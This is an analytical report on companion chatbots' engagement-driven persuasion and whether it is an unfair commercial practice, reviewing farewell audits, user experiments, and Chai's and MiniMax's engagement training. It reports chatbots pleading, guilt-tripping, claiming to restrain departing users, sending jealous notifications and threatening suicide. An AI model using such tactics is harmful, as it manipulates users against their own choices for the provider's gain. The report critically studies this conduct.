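# Engagement-optimizing persuasion by companion chatbots as an unfair commercial practice

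## What are companion chatbots, and what does consumer law mean by an unfair practice?

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product that a company offers for friendship, romance or emotional support. The user types or speaks, and a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to produce plausible wording) replies in the voice of a named character. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) begins its history of conversational programs with ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords to scripted answers and soon repeated itself. Current models can keep up a persona on almost any subject at any hour, which has made it possible for companies to sell simulated relationships.

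Some of these products plead with users to stay when they say goodbye, profess love for them, or message people who have been away. Their providers often earn more when the user stays. Whether such conduct is an unfair commercial practice depends on laws older than the products. In the EU, the law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (the Directive). In the United States, it is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which has banned unfair or deceptive acts or practices since 1938. The EU has no law specific to AI companions, according to *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service. The Commission's proposals from autumn 2026 are not yet law.

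Companion chatbots differ from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude mainly in purpose. General-purpose chatbots are meant for a wide range of tasks, though many people also turn to them for comfort. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which the European consumer organisations' umbrella group BEUC produced with a law clinic at Sciences Po, lists the features that companions share. They store what the user has told them, mirror the user's mood, have a humanlike name, face or voice, and are always available, sometimes starting the conversation themselves. In JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), staff of the Virginia legislature's technology commission conclude that it makes no sense for policy to separate companions from other chatbots that people use for company, because the same technology and design features produce the risks. That is a fair point about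 safety rules, but the distinction still has some use in consumer law, because the way a trader presents a product is part of the conduct under scrutiny, and only some of these companies market their chatbot as a friend.

Five apps recur in the research: Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) chose them from among the most-downloaded companion apps for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Replika, made by Luka, gives each user a single companion, an animated figure in a furnished room, under the slogan "The AI companion who cares". The other four are closer to catalogues of characters. PolyBuzz advertises more than 20 million characters, and Character.AI advertises "millions" that its users create. Talkie invites people to build a universe of their own, and Chai describes itself as a social AI platform. BEUC's testers found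 that a character on Character.AI opens with a short plot and that the whole exchange is role-play.

Companion chatbot users are hard to count. People had downloaded companion apps 220 million times worldwide by July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Character.AI reported more than 20 million monthly users that year. BEUC gives Replika about 40 million users in total, while *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports 30.7 million downloads but only about 542,000 monthly active users. The monthly figure better indicates how many people a plea or a notification could reach. Surveys suggest that one in 25 US adults uses a chatbot for companionship, and one in ten for emotional support or advice. BEUC found no public figure for EU users of either Replika or Character.AI, so outsiders cannot tell how many Europeans a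 given practice affects.

### How longer use earns money

The apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, and each of these rewards longer use in its own way.

Advertising is the simplest way to make money from engagement, because an app can show more adverts to someone who keeps coming back. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried adverts when De Freitas and colleagues did their study. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five companion apps screen by screen (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi). HiWaifu showed an unskippable full-screen video advert every time the user opened a chat.

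A flat subscription ties revenue to chat time less directly. An extra hour of chat brings in no extra fee and uses the provider's computing power. The provider earns money by getting free users to upgrade and paying users to renew. Replika has a free tier and three paid ones, and BEUC's testers could have a "friend" for free but had to pay for a girlfriend, a husband or a mentor. Voice messages, selfies and "secret messages" also required payment, and the prompts to upgrade grew more insistent at moments of high emotional or sexual engagement. Rauh and colleagues noticed that Replika places the companion's avatar in the background of its subscription screens. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many of their users over the long run, so each one who stays adds to what marketers call lifetime value, the total a company expects to earn from a customer.

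Companion apps also offer in-app purchases. All five apps in the study by Rauh and colleagues have a virtual currency. This makes it harder to see what an item costs in real money and tends to leave users with a small unspent balance, which gives them a reason to return. Replika users can spend theirs on clothes and personality traits for their companion.

Users' attachment to a chatbot may have commercial value. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Goutbeek (2026) compares chatbots with social networks. People stay on a social network because their friends are there. Chatbots lack this advantage, but a user who has grown fond of a particular character will not readily swap it for a rival's. His best evidence comes from Replika and OpenAI. Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, then reversed the decision after users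 described something like bereavement. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model and restored it within days after similar protests. These episodes show that attachment is strong enough to change a company's decisions, but not that either company set out to create it. Goutbeek also reports that the average Character.AI user spends 93 minutes a day in conversation.

Engagement optimization means designing or training a product to increase time spent, messages sent or return visits. In its design, for example, Linky gives users free currency every day. Rauh and colleagues found that it put the reward on the subscription screen, so anyone collecting it was likely to see the subscription offers too. In training, developers commonly have people judge a model's replies and then make the preferred kind more likely. People tend to prefer compliments and agreement, so a chatbot could drift towards clinging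 or flattering replies without anyone at the company having written one. Television writers do much the same as engagement optimizers when they end an episode on a cliffhanger, and the practice is not unlawful in itself.

A dark pattern is a narrower concept. It is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, for the provider's benefit. Most people who shop online have seen one, such as a pop-up that offers a discount in return for an email address and has a decline button labeled "No, I like paying full price". De Freitas and colleagues cite this label as an example of "confirm-shaming". It makes refusing slightly embarrassing, and some people will give their address to avoid that, even though the button works and the label doesn't misrepresent the offer.

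Deciding what counts as a dark pattern takes judgment. For most of their study, Rauh and colleagues had two researchers go through each app separately, and the pairs did not always agree. One disagreement was over a chat message in which a character expressed gratitude after the user bought something. Their definition also doesn't consider the designer's intent, so it is odd that the same team's policy briefing, the AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), which counts 276 dark patterns across the five apps, treats the presence of known dark patterns as sufficient evidence of intent. Such a count shows what is on the screen, but it doesn't establish why it is there or whether it breaks any law.

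### What consumer law regulates

Consumer law covers how traders influence people as well as what they sell. A kettle that catches fire raises a question of product safety. A shop that falsely claims a kettle is the last one in stock to sell it breaks separate rules on commercial practices, and the buyer need not prove that the kettle is defective.

The Directive separates misleading practices, aggressive practices and practices that are unfair in some other way. The false claim about stock is misleading. A door-to-door salesman who won't leave until the householder signs is using aggressive pressure, even if everything he says is true. The third category exists because traders keep finding methods that fit neither description. Section 5 has only two categories, deceptive and unfair, so pressure without a lie has to qualify as unfair. Each category has its own legal test, and a practice that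 doesn't meet one test may still meet another.

A consumer authority can act against an unfair commercial practice even when each customer loses only a few euros or, if the law covers lost time, a few minutes. Liability for a death is a separate matter, though public argument about companion chatbots has centred on deaths, especially teenage suicides, and on families' lawsuits.

In the EU, national authorities enforce the Directive, and each member state has its own arrangements. The European Commission coordinates these authorities when a practice crosses borders, publishes guidance on what the Directive means, and proposes new legislation, but it does not fine traders under the Directive. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5, and private individuals cannot sue under it. State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer statutes, many of which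 also let consumers sue.

In the United States, a complaint can therefore go to many authorities. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies* (2025), a coalition of advocacy groups sent a single complaint to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all fifty states and the District of Columbia. It concerned chatbot characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that posed as mental health professionals. The complaint mainly alleges deception, the most familiar kind of violation in consumer law. A chatbot that begs its user not to leave is harder to classify under that law.

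### Three test cases

Three short cases provide concrete facts for applying the legal tests. The cases are hypothetical, but each draws on messages or features that researchers have recorded. In each, the user is an adult who knows that the character is software, so the cases do not cover the separate problems of child users and of chatbots that pass for human.

1. The goodbye. A user writes that it is late and she is going to bed. The chatbot replies that it exists only for her and begs her to stay. This is a guilt-inducing goodbye, a reply to a farewell that makes the user feel bad about leaving. It belongs to a wider group, manipulative farewells, which also includes replies that delay the user by arousing curiosity. De Freitas and colleagues give almost the same words as an example of the tactic: "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." Nobody asks the user for money. The only choice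 in front of her is whether to close the app.

2. The declaration. A user pays a monthly fee for a companion, and it tells him that it loves him and misses him when he is away. Statements of this kind are simulated attachment. When Rauh and colleagues told Nomi that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, the reply included the words "I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". In the test case the user has not threatened to leave and the message asks nothing of him. If the statement is untrue, it is also, quite possibly, what he is paying for.

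3. The notification. Hours after the user has closed the app, her phone lights up with a message in the character's voice. It says that it is lonely and offers her a photo, which costs money. This is a retention nudge, a prompt or notification meant to keep a user in the service or bring the user back. The separate pieces are real. De Freitas and colleagues describe a chatbot that answers a goodbye by mentioning a selfie it has just taken, and BEUC found selfies behind Replika's paywall and reminder emails from Character.AI after a spell of inactivity. The company starts this exchange, at a time of its own choosing, and there is a price attached.

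## What do companion chatbots do to keep users talking?

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets. Goodbyes were more common after longer conversations, and on some apps users then said goodbye over half the time, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). A goodbye tells the app directly that the user is about to leave, which an online shop has to infer from mouse movements. De Freitas told the Gazette that companies that make money from engagement will be tempted to use that moment.

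### Six replies to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, staging 1,200 farewells, 200 on each app. The apps were Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie, PolyBuzz and Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness. OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot, then sent a goodbye picked at random from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected the chatbot's next reply. Every conversation started afresh, with a new profile on Replika and a randomly chosen popular character on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so that no reply could draw on earlier chats.

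Two authors then independently coded the replies, using six categories they had developed from reading the material. Their agreement score, where 1 is perfect, was at least 0.91 on every app, and they counted only replies they agreed on. The table lists the six tactics, with counts calculated from the published percentages for the five apps other than Flourish.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Example | Replies per 1,000 farewells |
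|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | Holds out a reward for staying | An offer to show a selfie | 58 |
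| Physical or coercive restraint | Describes holding the user back, or refuses permission to go | "No, you're not going." | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | No mention of the farewell | 12 |

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of farewells, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average for these five apps is 37.4%, or 374 replies in 1,000. The counts in the table add up to slightly more than 374 because some replies combined two tactics. Flourish used none, and including it would lower the average to about 31%.

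Some press reports give the rate as 43%, a figure from an earlier draft. The team's April 2026 summary still gives it as "over one-third". Karpas (2026), who interviewed De Freitas for the podcast report *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, puts it at nearly 40%.

The headline figure covers replies of very different strength. Those coded as premature exit include mild ones such as "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might say. Excluding that category leaves 246 of the 1,000 farewells, about a quarter, that drew a more pointed reply. The guilt-inducing goodbye in the first test case, which tells the user that her going to bed causes pain, corresponds to emotional neglect, which still appeared in about 8% of farewells.

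A user's chance of meeting one of these tactics in a given conversation is probably lower than 37.4%, because most conversations end without a goodbye. Multiplying the share of conversations that contain a farewell by the share of farewells that drew a manipulative reply suggests that 4% to 9% of conversations would include such a reply, or about one every two or three weeks for a daily user. This estimate is rough because the two shares come from different sets of conversations, and the 37.4% average gives each app equal weight regardless of how many people use it.

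The method has other weaknesses. The study's own authors coded the replies and knew what they were looking for, although their high agreement suggests that the categories were at least clear. The user was software with no history with the character, so the audit cannot show how a companion would have answered someone it had talked with for two years. The team collected the replies before the end of May 2025, since it reused them in an experiment that month. Companies often replace their models, so newer ones may answer differently.

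De Freitas and colleagues see Flourish as evidence that manipulative farewells are not inevitable, and it does show that a companion app can accept 200 goodbyes in a row. But Flourish may differ from the other apps in its model, instructions and characters as well as its purpose, and one app isn't enough to tell which of these made the difference.

### Away from the goodbye

Companion apps may also contact users who leave without saying goodbye. Rauh and colleagues left each of their five apps unopened for 4 hours and then for 25, and recorded what the apps sent. All five used what game researchers call playing by appointment, which means giving people a reason to return on the app's schedule. Replika, Paradot and Linky gave a daily reward in virtual currency. The others used different prompts, such as a character expressing worry about the user's absence or an unprompted notification. Linky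 also sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and users who wanted to turn them off had to find at least four settings on two screens.

The characters also professed a bond with the user almost at once, which they could appeal to when the researchers announced that they would unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi gave the most emotional reply, saying it would miss the user deeply. Replika asked, "what's making you want to cancel our chats?" HiWaifu's character was mildly reproachful and then walked away, while Paradot's sent only a portrait with a blank expression. These examples are one message per app, so they don't show how often chatbots reply this way. They suggest that a chatbot can also send a manipulative farewell when a user is about to stop paying.

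*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes what the behaviour looks like over months. Chen and Hiniker held interviews of about an hour with 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chat logs in response to prompts about particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation.

Several participants described a chatbot that seemed to need looking after. When one woman said good morning to her companion on Maoxiang, a Chinese companion app, and told him that she loved him, he would ask over and over whether she meant it. When a man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it said it had begun to wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what was worrying it, and the conversation turned from his tiredness to the chatbot's supposed fears.

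Software that solicits care is older than language models. Karpas compares companion chatbots with the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy whose digital creature died if its owner neglected it. Many owners became devoted to it although they knew it was a toy. The Tamagotchi could only beep, whereas a companion chatbot can ask its user whether she really loves it.

Other companions pushed the relationship forward. A Character.AI character took one participant to an imaginary playground and more or less proposed. Participants also described chatbots that ended every turn with a question, so the conversation never reached a natural close. One woman said that when she was about to delete Replika, what her companion said made her second-guess the decision. Another was visiting her human boyfriend's city when she got phone notifications, written as if by her Character.AI companion, asking where she was and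 why she was with someone else. This is close to the third test case, except that no price was involved.

In the worst episode, a woman tried to end her relationship with a Character.AI character that had become insulting and controlling, and it threatened suicide. The threat frightened her, even though she knew no one could actually die. Another user had based the character on a figure from a novel who had a mental illness, which matters in deciding who is responsible.

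Only one of the accounts connects a companion's behavior directly to a payment. On an app called BIMOBIMO, a participant's companion would angrily block her after an argument, and winning him back used up her daily allowance of free messages. "Then you have to pay for more," she told the researchers. A company that sells messages can profit from such quarrels, but her account doesn't establish that BIMOBIMO planned this.

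Chen and Hiniker propose calling these tactics relationship-based deceptive patterns, which they define as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interest and not their own. The term covers older tricks such as confirm-shaming. It also covers the six farewell tactics, jealous notifications and staged quarrels, which all work only on someone who treats the chatbot, at least a little, as a person with feelings. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes the same mechanism in people who feel addicted to chatbots, and quotes an appeal to "the love that we shared".

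A sample of sixteen people is enough to show that these things happen on several products and in several countries, and how they feel to users, but it is far too small to show how often they happen. The researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, approaching people who had already posted about their relationships, and let participants choose which excerpts to share. Both steps favour dramatic stories. Some of the material is also less damning than the title suggests. When the Replika user said that she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that this might be good for her, then added that she would always have the companion.

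Six of the 16 had their relationship with a general-purpose chatbot (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok). Clinging talk can therefore appear in products not sold mainly as companions, which suggests that it does not always come from a deliberate retention strategy.

### Where the behaviour comes from

Chatbots resist goodbyes partly because they imitate their training text, and people often take a long time to leave a conversation. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that a person might say goodbye ten times before going. Fiction adds another bias, because novels usually include partings for drama. A model trained on such scenes may well produce "Don't go" as the most likely next line, even without commercial pressure.

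Role-play makes this more likely, since the chatbot may take the user's goodbye for part of the story. "It's time for me to head out", another of the farewells in the audit, could be a line of dialogue, and a character that grabs the speaker's arm may be playing the scene. In *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, an account of the role-play model it released in January 2026, Talkie's developer MiniMax complains that many models let two characters go on chatting after they have said goodbye and walked apart. The new model instead jumps ahead with narration such as "Three hours later..." This makes for a better story, but a user who really meant to go to bed now has a new scene in front of her.

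Personas are another source. A persona is a written description of a character that the model receives along with the conversation. On apps with a catalogue of personas, users write most of them. Linky has a category called "Yandere", a Japanese fiction term for a lover whose devotion turns obsessive and sometimes violent. Anyone who picks such a character has asked for possessiveness, at least within the story. Popular personas can also affect the underlying model. MiniMax once found that "Domineering CEOs" were overrepresented in the material it uses to generate training dialogue. This would have tilted the model towards aggressive personalities, so the company changed its sampling to spread the character types evenly.

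User-written personas can't explain all manipulative farewells, because Replika has no catalogue of user-made characters and still produced such farewells 31% of the time with brand-new profiles.

That leaves engagement optimization in training, which rewards a model for whatever keeps people in conversation.

### How Chai trained for longer conversations

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) is the fullest public description of such training. It explains how Chai's developers made their chatbot more engaging and measured the results on live users. The models are now outdated, but the logic is easy to follow.

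The team started with GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and trained it further on novels and other literature. They chose literature because ordinary dialogue data had made the replies bland.

The developers next needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Paying people to rate replies would have been slow and expensive, so they based the ratings on users' behaviour. They had 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and knew how many more messages the user sent after each one. They labelled a reply 1, for engaging, if the user sent at least K more messages, and 0 otherwise. With K set to 1, any reply the user answered counted as engaging. In live tests, K = 2 worked best.

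These labels trained a second and much smaller model, called a reward model. Given a possible reply r and the conversation so far, it estimates

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, conversation so far),

where y is the label. In plain words, R(r) is the probability that the user will keep writing after reading that reply.

The last step took place during the chat. For each turn, the chatbot drafted four replies, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. The chatbot's parameters did not change. Drafting 16 replies lengthened conversations further, but doubling the number of drafts also doubled the computation required, so the team stayed with four.

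Chai tested the system by giving some users the chatbot with the reward model and others the chatbot without it. A reward model trained on 12 million labelled replies raised the average number of user messages per session by about 51%, and the largest increase in the paper is 70%. The developers also measured small effects, such as a 3% drop in conversation length from one extra second of delay.

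Suppose a user writes that she is going to bed. One draft reply wishes her good night, and another reads "Before you go, there's something I never told you." If people in the data tended to answer lines like the second, the reward model will score it higher and the user will see it. A reply that lets the user go is normally the last one in its conversation, so it gets a label of 0 however kind it was. The system therefore learns to give gracious goodbyes low scores, even if nobody writes a rule about farewells.

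This is inferred from the method, since Irvine and colleagues do not report how their chatbot answered farewells, and two facts count against it. The first is that Chai, the company with the best-documented engagement training, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies to farewells among the five apps, at 13.5%, though its system may have changed a good deal between 2023 and the audit.

In a thirty-day test, Chai's developers compared different labels for choosing replies. Choosing replies that kept the conversation going made sessions 23.6% longer and raised retention, the share of users still active on day 30, by 12.1%. Choosing replies that users were unlikely to reject with the "retry" button, which asks for a different answer, lengthened sessions by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two labels raised retention most, by 30.3%. The replies that most lengthen sessions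 are therefore not quite the ones that best retain users. In their paper, the developers say companies will often want to optimise retention, and a company that does so has some reason to avoid replies that annoy people.

### What is known of current practice

MiniMax says that until the middle of 2024 it judged new models for Talkie and its Chinese sister app, Xingye, much as Chai had, using live tests of how long users stayed with the app, how much time they spent on it and how many turns they took. It moved away from these tests mainly because a comparison could take more than a week. Users attached to a character also protested when a new model changed the character's voice.

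In their place, MiniMax built an automated test in which models play out 100-turn conversations and another model checks them for faults. One fault is "AI Silence", a reply without "hooks" that invite the user to answer. To create training dialogue, the company generates several candidate turns and keeps those that score best for "narrative engagement", among other qualities. It then adjusts the model using feedback from its own data specialists. The company says the automated test correlates closely with performance among real users. Engagement is therefore still a target, though a less direct one than in Chai's system.

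Penalizing replies that lack hooks does not necessarily make a chatbot plead with users to stay. The penalty makes sense in the middle of a story, where a reply that gives the other player nothing to respond to is a bad one. It is harder to justify at a farewell, because the right reply to "good night" has no hook. MiniMax does not mention an exception for users who want to stop. Talkie's rate of 57% predates the new model, so the effect of the current method on real goodbyes is unknown.

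Outsiders know less about the other apps. De Freitas and colleagues do not establish whether the farewells result from optimisation or developers' instructions, or are a side effect of fine-tuning. They also do not establish whether the designers know how common the farewells are.

### What companies intended

Chai's developers, Irvine and colleagues, state that they want chatbots that "prioritize user engagement to enhance retention". MiniMax reports that long-term retention depends on whether the user and the character can form a stable emotional connection, and adds, "We continuously deepen emotional bonds while providing new stimuli". The company thus treats attachment as a cause of retention and works to increase it, which goes further than wanting an entertaining product. Both companies also present engagement as a sign that users are enjoying themselves. Chai's developers assumed that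 people talk longer when they find the replies captivating, and did not test whether people might also stay because leaving had become awkward.

Intent is even clearer in the parts of an app that do not depend on a language model. A model may improvise a plea, but a person has to set up a daily reward or decide to turn notifications on by default. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky and Paradot gave users virtual currency for enabling notifications, a reward that could have little purpose except to bring people back. For the same reason, the notification in the third test case is stronger evidence of its sender's purpose than the goodbye in the first, even if a model wrote both.

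No published document shows a company instructing its chatbot to plead with departing users, or choosing a model because it did. The case for intent rests on inference from the companies' motive, the frequency of the tactics on some apps, and the fact that Flourish does without them. Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but their evidence is what users saw and felt, and six of those users were talking to general-purpose chatbots. The same messages could come from a deliberate instruction, a reward model that no one examined closely, or training on many novels.

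It is easier to show that a company knew how its chatbot answered a goodbye than to show that it intended those answers. The audit was published in 2025 with the names of the apps and their rates, and newspapers reported it widely. A company on that list may not have known about its chatbot's answers in early 2025, but it would struggle to claim ignorance at the end of 2026, when it could check by running a few hundred test conversations and having a person read the replies.

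## Do the tactics work, and do they harm users?

Critics say that manipulative farewells delay the user's exit, make people dependent on the chatbot, and lead to serious injury. Good experiments support the claim about delay. The evidence on dependence is weaker, and it concerns how chatbots behave in general more than how they answer a goodbye. There are case histories and lawsuits about serious injury, but no experiments.

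### What happened after a scripted goodbye

The best test of whether the tactics delay users from leaving is an experiment that De Freitas and colleagues ran in May 2025 with 1,161 US adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the team had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants then saw a notice that the required time was over, chose one of three goodbyes, such as "I'm going to head off now", and sent it. Jessie answered with one of six randomly assigned replies. The control group got a friendly goodbye that wished them a calm and peaceful day. The other five replies were manipulative messages copied from the audit of real apps, and they covered every tactic except ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then leave by clicking a button and confirming, or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table gives the averages for what they did next.

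| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Further words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye (control) | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

All five manipulative replies beat the control on all three measures, by margins too large to put down to chance.

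The result that reached the public was that the tactics raise engagement "up to 14-fold", as the Harvard Gazette put it. That figure comes from the message count for a single reply, the curiosity hook "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The control group sent 0.23 messages on average, so at least three-quarters of them sent nothing. The gain over that baseline is

(3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 ≈ 14.7.

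The hook gained about 3.4 messages and 82 seconds. The baseline was so close to zero that almost any response would look large as a multiple of it. If everyone in the control group had sent one message, the same absolute gain would have been a little over threefold. Some of the gain is built into the wording, because Jessie announced "one more thing" and people had to write back to find out what it was. The guilt-inducing goodbye, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", gained 0.7 messages and 26 seconds.

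These are small amounts of time. If 4% to 9% of conversations include a manipulative farewell, as estimated earlier, someone who has one conversation a day would lose roughly 6 to 45 minutes a year. An app with a million such users would gain roughly 100,000 to 750,000 hours a year in which it could show adverts.

That estimate assumes that real users respond as the participants did, which is doubtful. The participants said goodbye because a notice told them to, and none of them was tired or had a long history with Jessie. They also believed they were earning a flat fee, which gave them a reason to finish quickly; the team paid a bonus for extra minutes but didn't mention it beforehand. Random assignment makes the comparison between replies sound, but the number of seconds could be quite different for someone saying good night to a companion of two years.

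### Why people stayed

After the chat, participants rated how angry, curious, guilty and entertained they had felt when they read the reply. De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate factor. For example, if a reply makes people more curious, and more curious people write more, then part of the reply's effect occurs through curiosity.

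Curiosity accounted for the hook's effect on how many messages and words people wrote and how long they stayed. Anger accounted for part of the effect of every manipulative reply on messages and words, but not on time, which is consistent with people sending an angry retort and then leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment accounted for any of the effects. The enjoyment result weakens the obvious defence of these replies, that people stayed because they were having fun.

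Guilt does not seem to have kept these participants in the chat, although the plea "I exist solely for you", which some would call a guilt trip, may be written to cause it. De Freitas and colleagues had partly expected this, since people mostly feel guilty towards someone they are close to, and participants had spent only 15 minutes with Jessie. The mediation results are also less secure than the main ones, because the team randomised the replies but not the emotions, and participants reported their feelings from memory.

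Two of the paper's authors read 250 conversations in which the participant sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, 50 for each of the five replies. In 75.4% of them, the participant said again that they wanted to leave, so much of the extra engagement consisted of people repeating their goodbye.

Participants' tone varied with the chatbot's reply. Everyone in the sample who answered the hook showed curiosity, compared with 2.1% of those who answered the plea. More than half of those who answered the plea were polite, and about a fifth pushed back. One participant reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". These percentages leave out everyone who closed the chat without answering. Still, a person who has to say goodbye twice has, by their own account, stayed longer than they wanted to. That is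 better evidence that the tactics interfere with a choice than a multiple of a very small number.

In June 2025 the team repeated the test of the hook with a nationally representative sample of 1,160 US adults, half of whom chatted for 5 minutes beforehand and half for 15. The hook prolonged the chat again, and the length of the earlier conversation made no difference. Curiosity was about 17 points higher on a 100-point scale after the hook than after a neutral goodbye, while enjoyment hardly differed. So the hook works without attachment, but the experiment did not test the pleas, which could well depend more on a longer relationship.

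### Which replies put people off

In the last experiment, 1,137 US adults read a short exchange from a fictional app called Companiona and rated it on scales from 0 to 100. They judged all five tactics more manipulative than a neutral "Okay. That's all for now", but the tactics differed in how much they made people want to stop using the app. That intention averaged 46 after the neutral reply, 74 after the reply that grabbed the user's arm, and 70 after "I exist solely for you". After the hook it was 43, no different from the neutral reply. Willingness to warn other people followed the same pattern.

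The ratings of legal liability are harder to interpret. The arm-grabbing reply and the plea both scored about 76, but even the neutral reply scored 58, which suggests that people were partly expressing a view about such companies in general. When asked whether the company deserved to be sued, people gave much lower scores, 17 for the neutral reply and 37 for the arm-grabbing one. Leaving-too-soon replies ("You're leaving already?") scored slightly higher on perceived liability than the neutral reply, 66 against 58, although De Freitas and colleagues write that these replies carried no extra risk for the firm. Among twenty such comparisons, one difference of that size could easily be chance.

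The reply that holds people longest is therefore the one they resent least. A company that looked only at its own figures would have some reason to drop the pleas, which gain a few seconds and drive users away, and to keep the hooks, in which the chatbot always has one more thing to say. Competition may protect consumers from the pleas, but it offers much less protection from the hooks.

This doesn't explain why real apps use replies that beg users to stay. Either nobody has tuned those replies, or attached users react less badly to them than strangers reading about Companiona, an imaginary app. In any case, people's intentions to quit an imaginary app are a weak guide to who cancels a real one.

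### Dependence

A chatbot could make people dependent without objecting when they say goodbye. Researchers have run several relevant trials lasting weeks, but these varied the chatbot's general manner or whether people used one at all. None isolated the effect of how a chatbot responds to goodbyes.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tried to vary how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship while changing as little else as possible. Relationship-seeking includes professing emotions, claiming lived experience and showing personal investment in the user, so it overlaps heavily with simulated attachment. In an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, the team found a direction v in the activations (the numbers the model computes while producing text) that corresponds to this behaviour, and added λv to the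 activations as the model wrote. The model was most effusive with λ at 1, behaved normally at 0, and was cold and formal at −1. The median model released in 2025 would sit at about 0.28 on this scale.

They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five values of λ. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about emotional and personal matters and others about British politics. Those with the relationship-seeking versions reported 6.0 points more sadness at the end of conversations, on a 100-point scale, than those with the relationship-avoiding ones. They also wanted future AI companionship more, by 5.8 points. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4.

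Addiction researchers distinguish wanting something from liking it, and Kirk and colleagues looked for people who came to want an AI more while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants overall. They estimate that one additional person shows it for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations are also emotional. This is the best experimental evidence that a chatbot's manner can encourage something like dependence. It falls well short of a diagnosis, since the pattern is a trend in ratings over four weeks and doesn't show whether anyone neglected work, sleep or friends.

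Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 rather than rising steadily with the dose, and people liked the most effusive version less. Moderate warmth, close to what ordinary products already show, may increase attachment more than theatrical devotion does. In the second test case, where a subscriber's companion says it loves him, an understated declaration is therefore not necessarily harmless.

At the end of this trial, participants could choose to say goodbye to their AI, although this took extra time, and 44% did. Those who did had reported far more sadness at parting than the rest (66 points versus 36). If real users are similar, manipulative farewells disproportionately reach attached users, because they are more likely to say goodbye.

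Making the chatbot relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding had no measurable effect on users' emotional or social health. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health, a measure of loneliness and social ties, was 0.04, also compatible with zero. These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects over a month, good or bad. Talking about emotional matters rather than politics left people with slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than a separate group who had used the AI only once, so the emotional conversations may have been more unhelpful than harmful.

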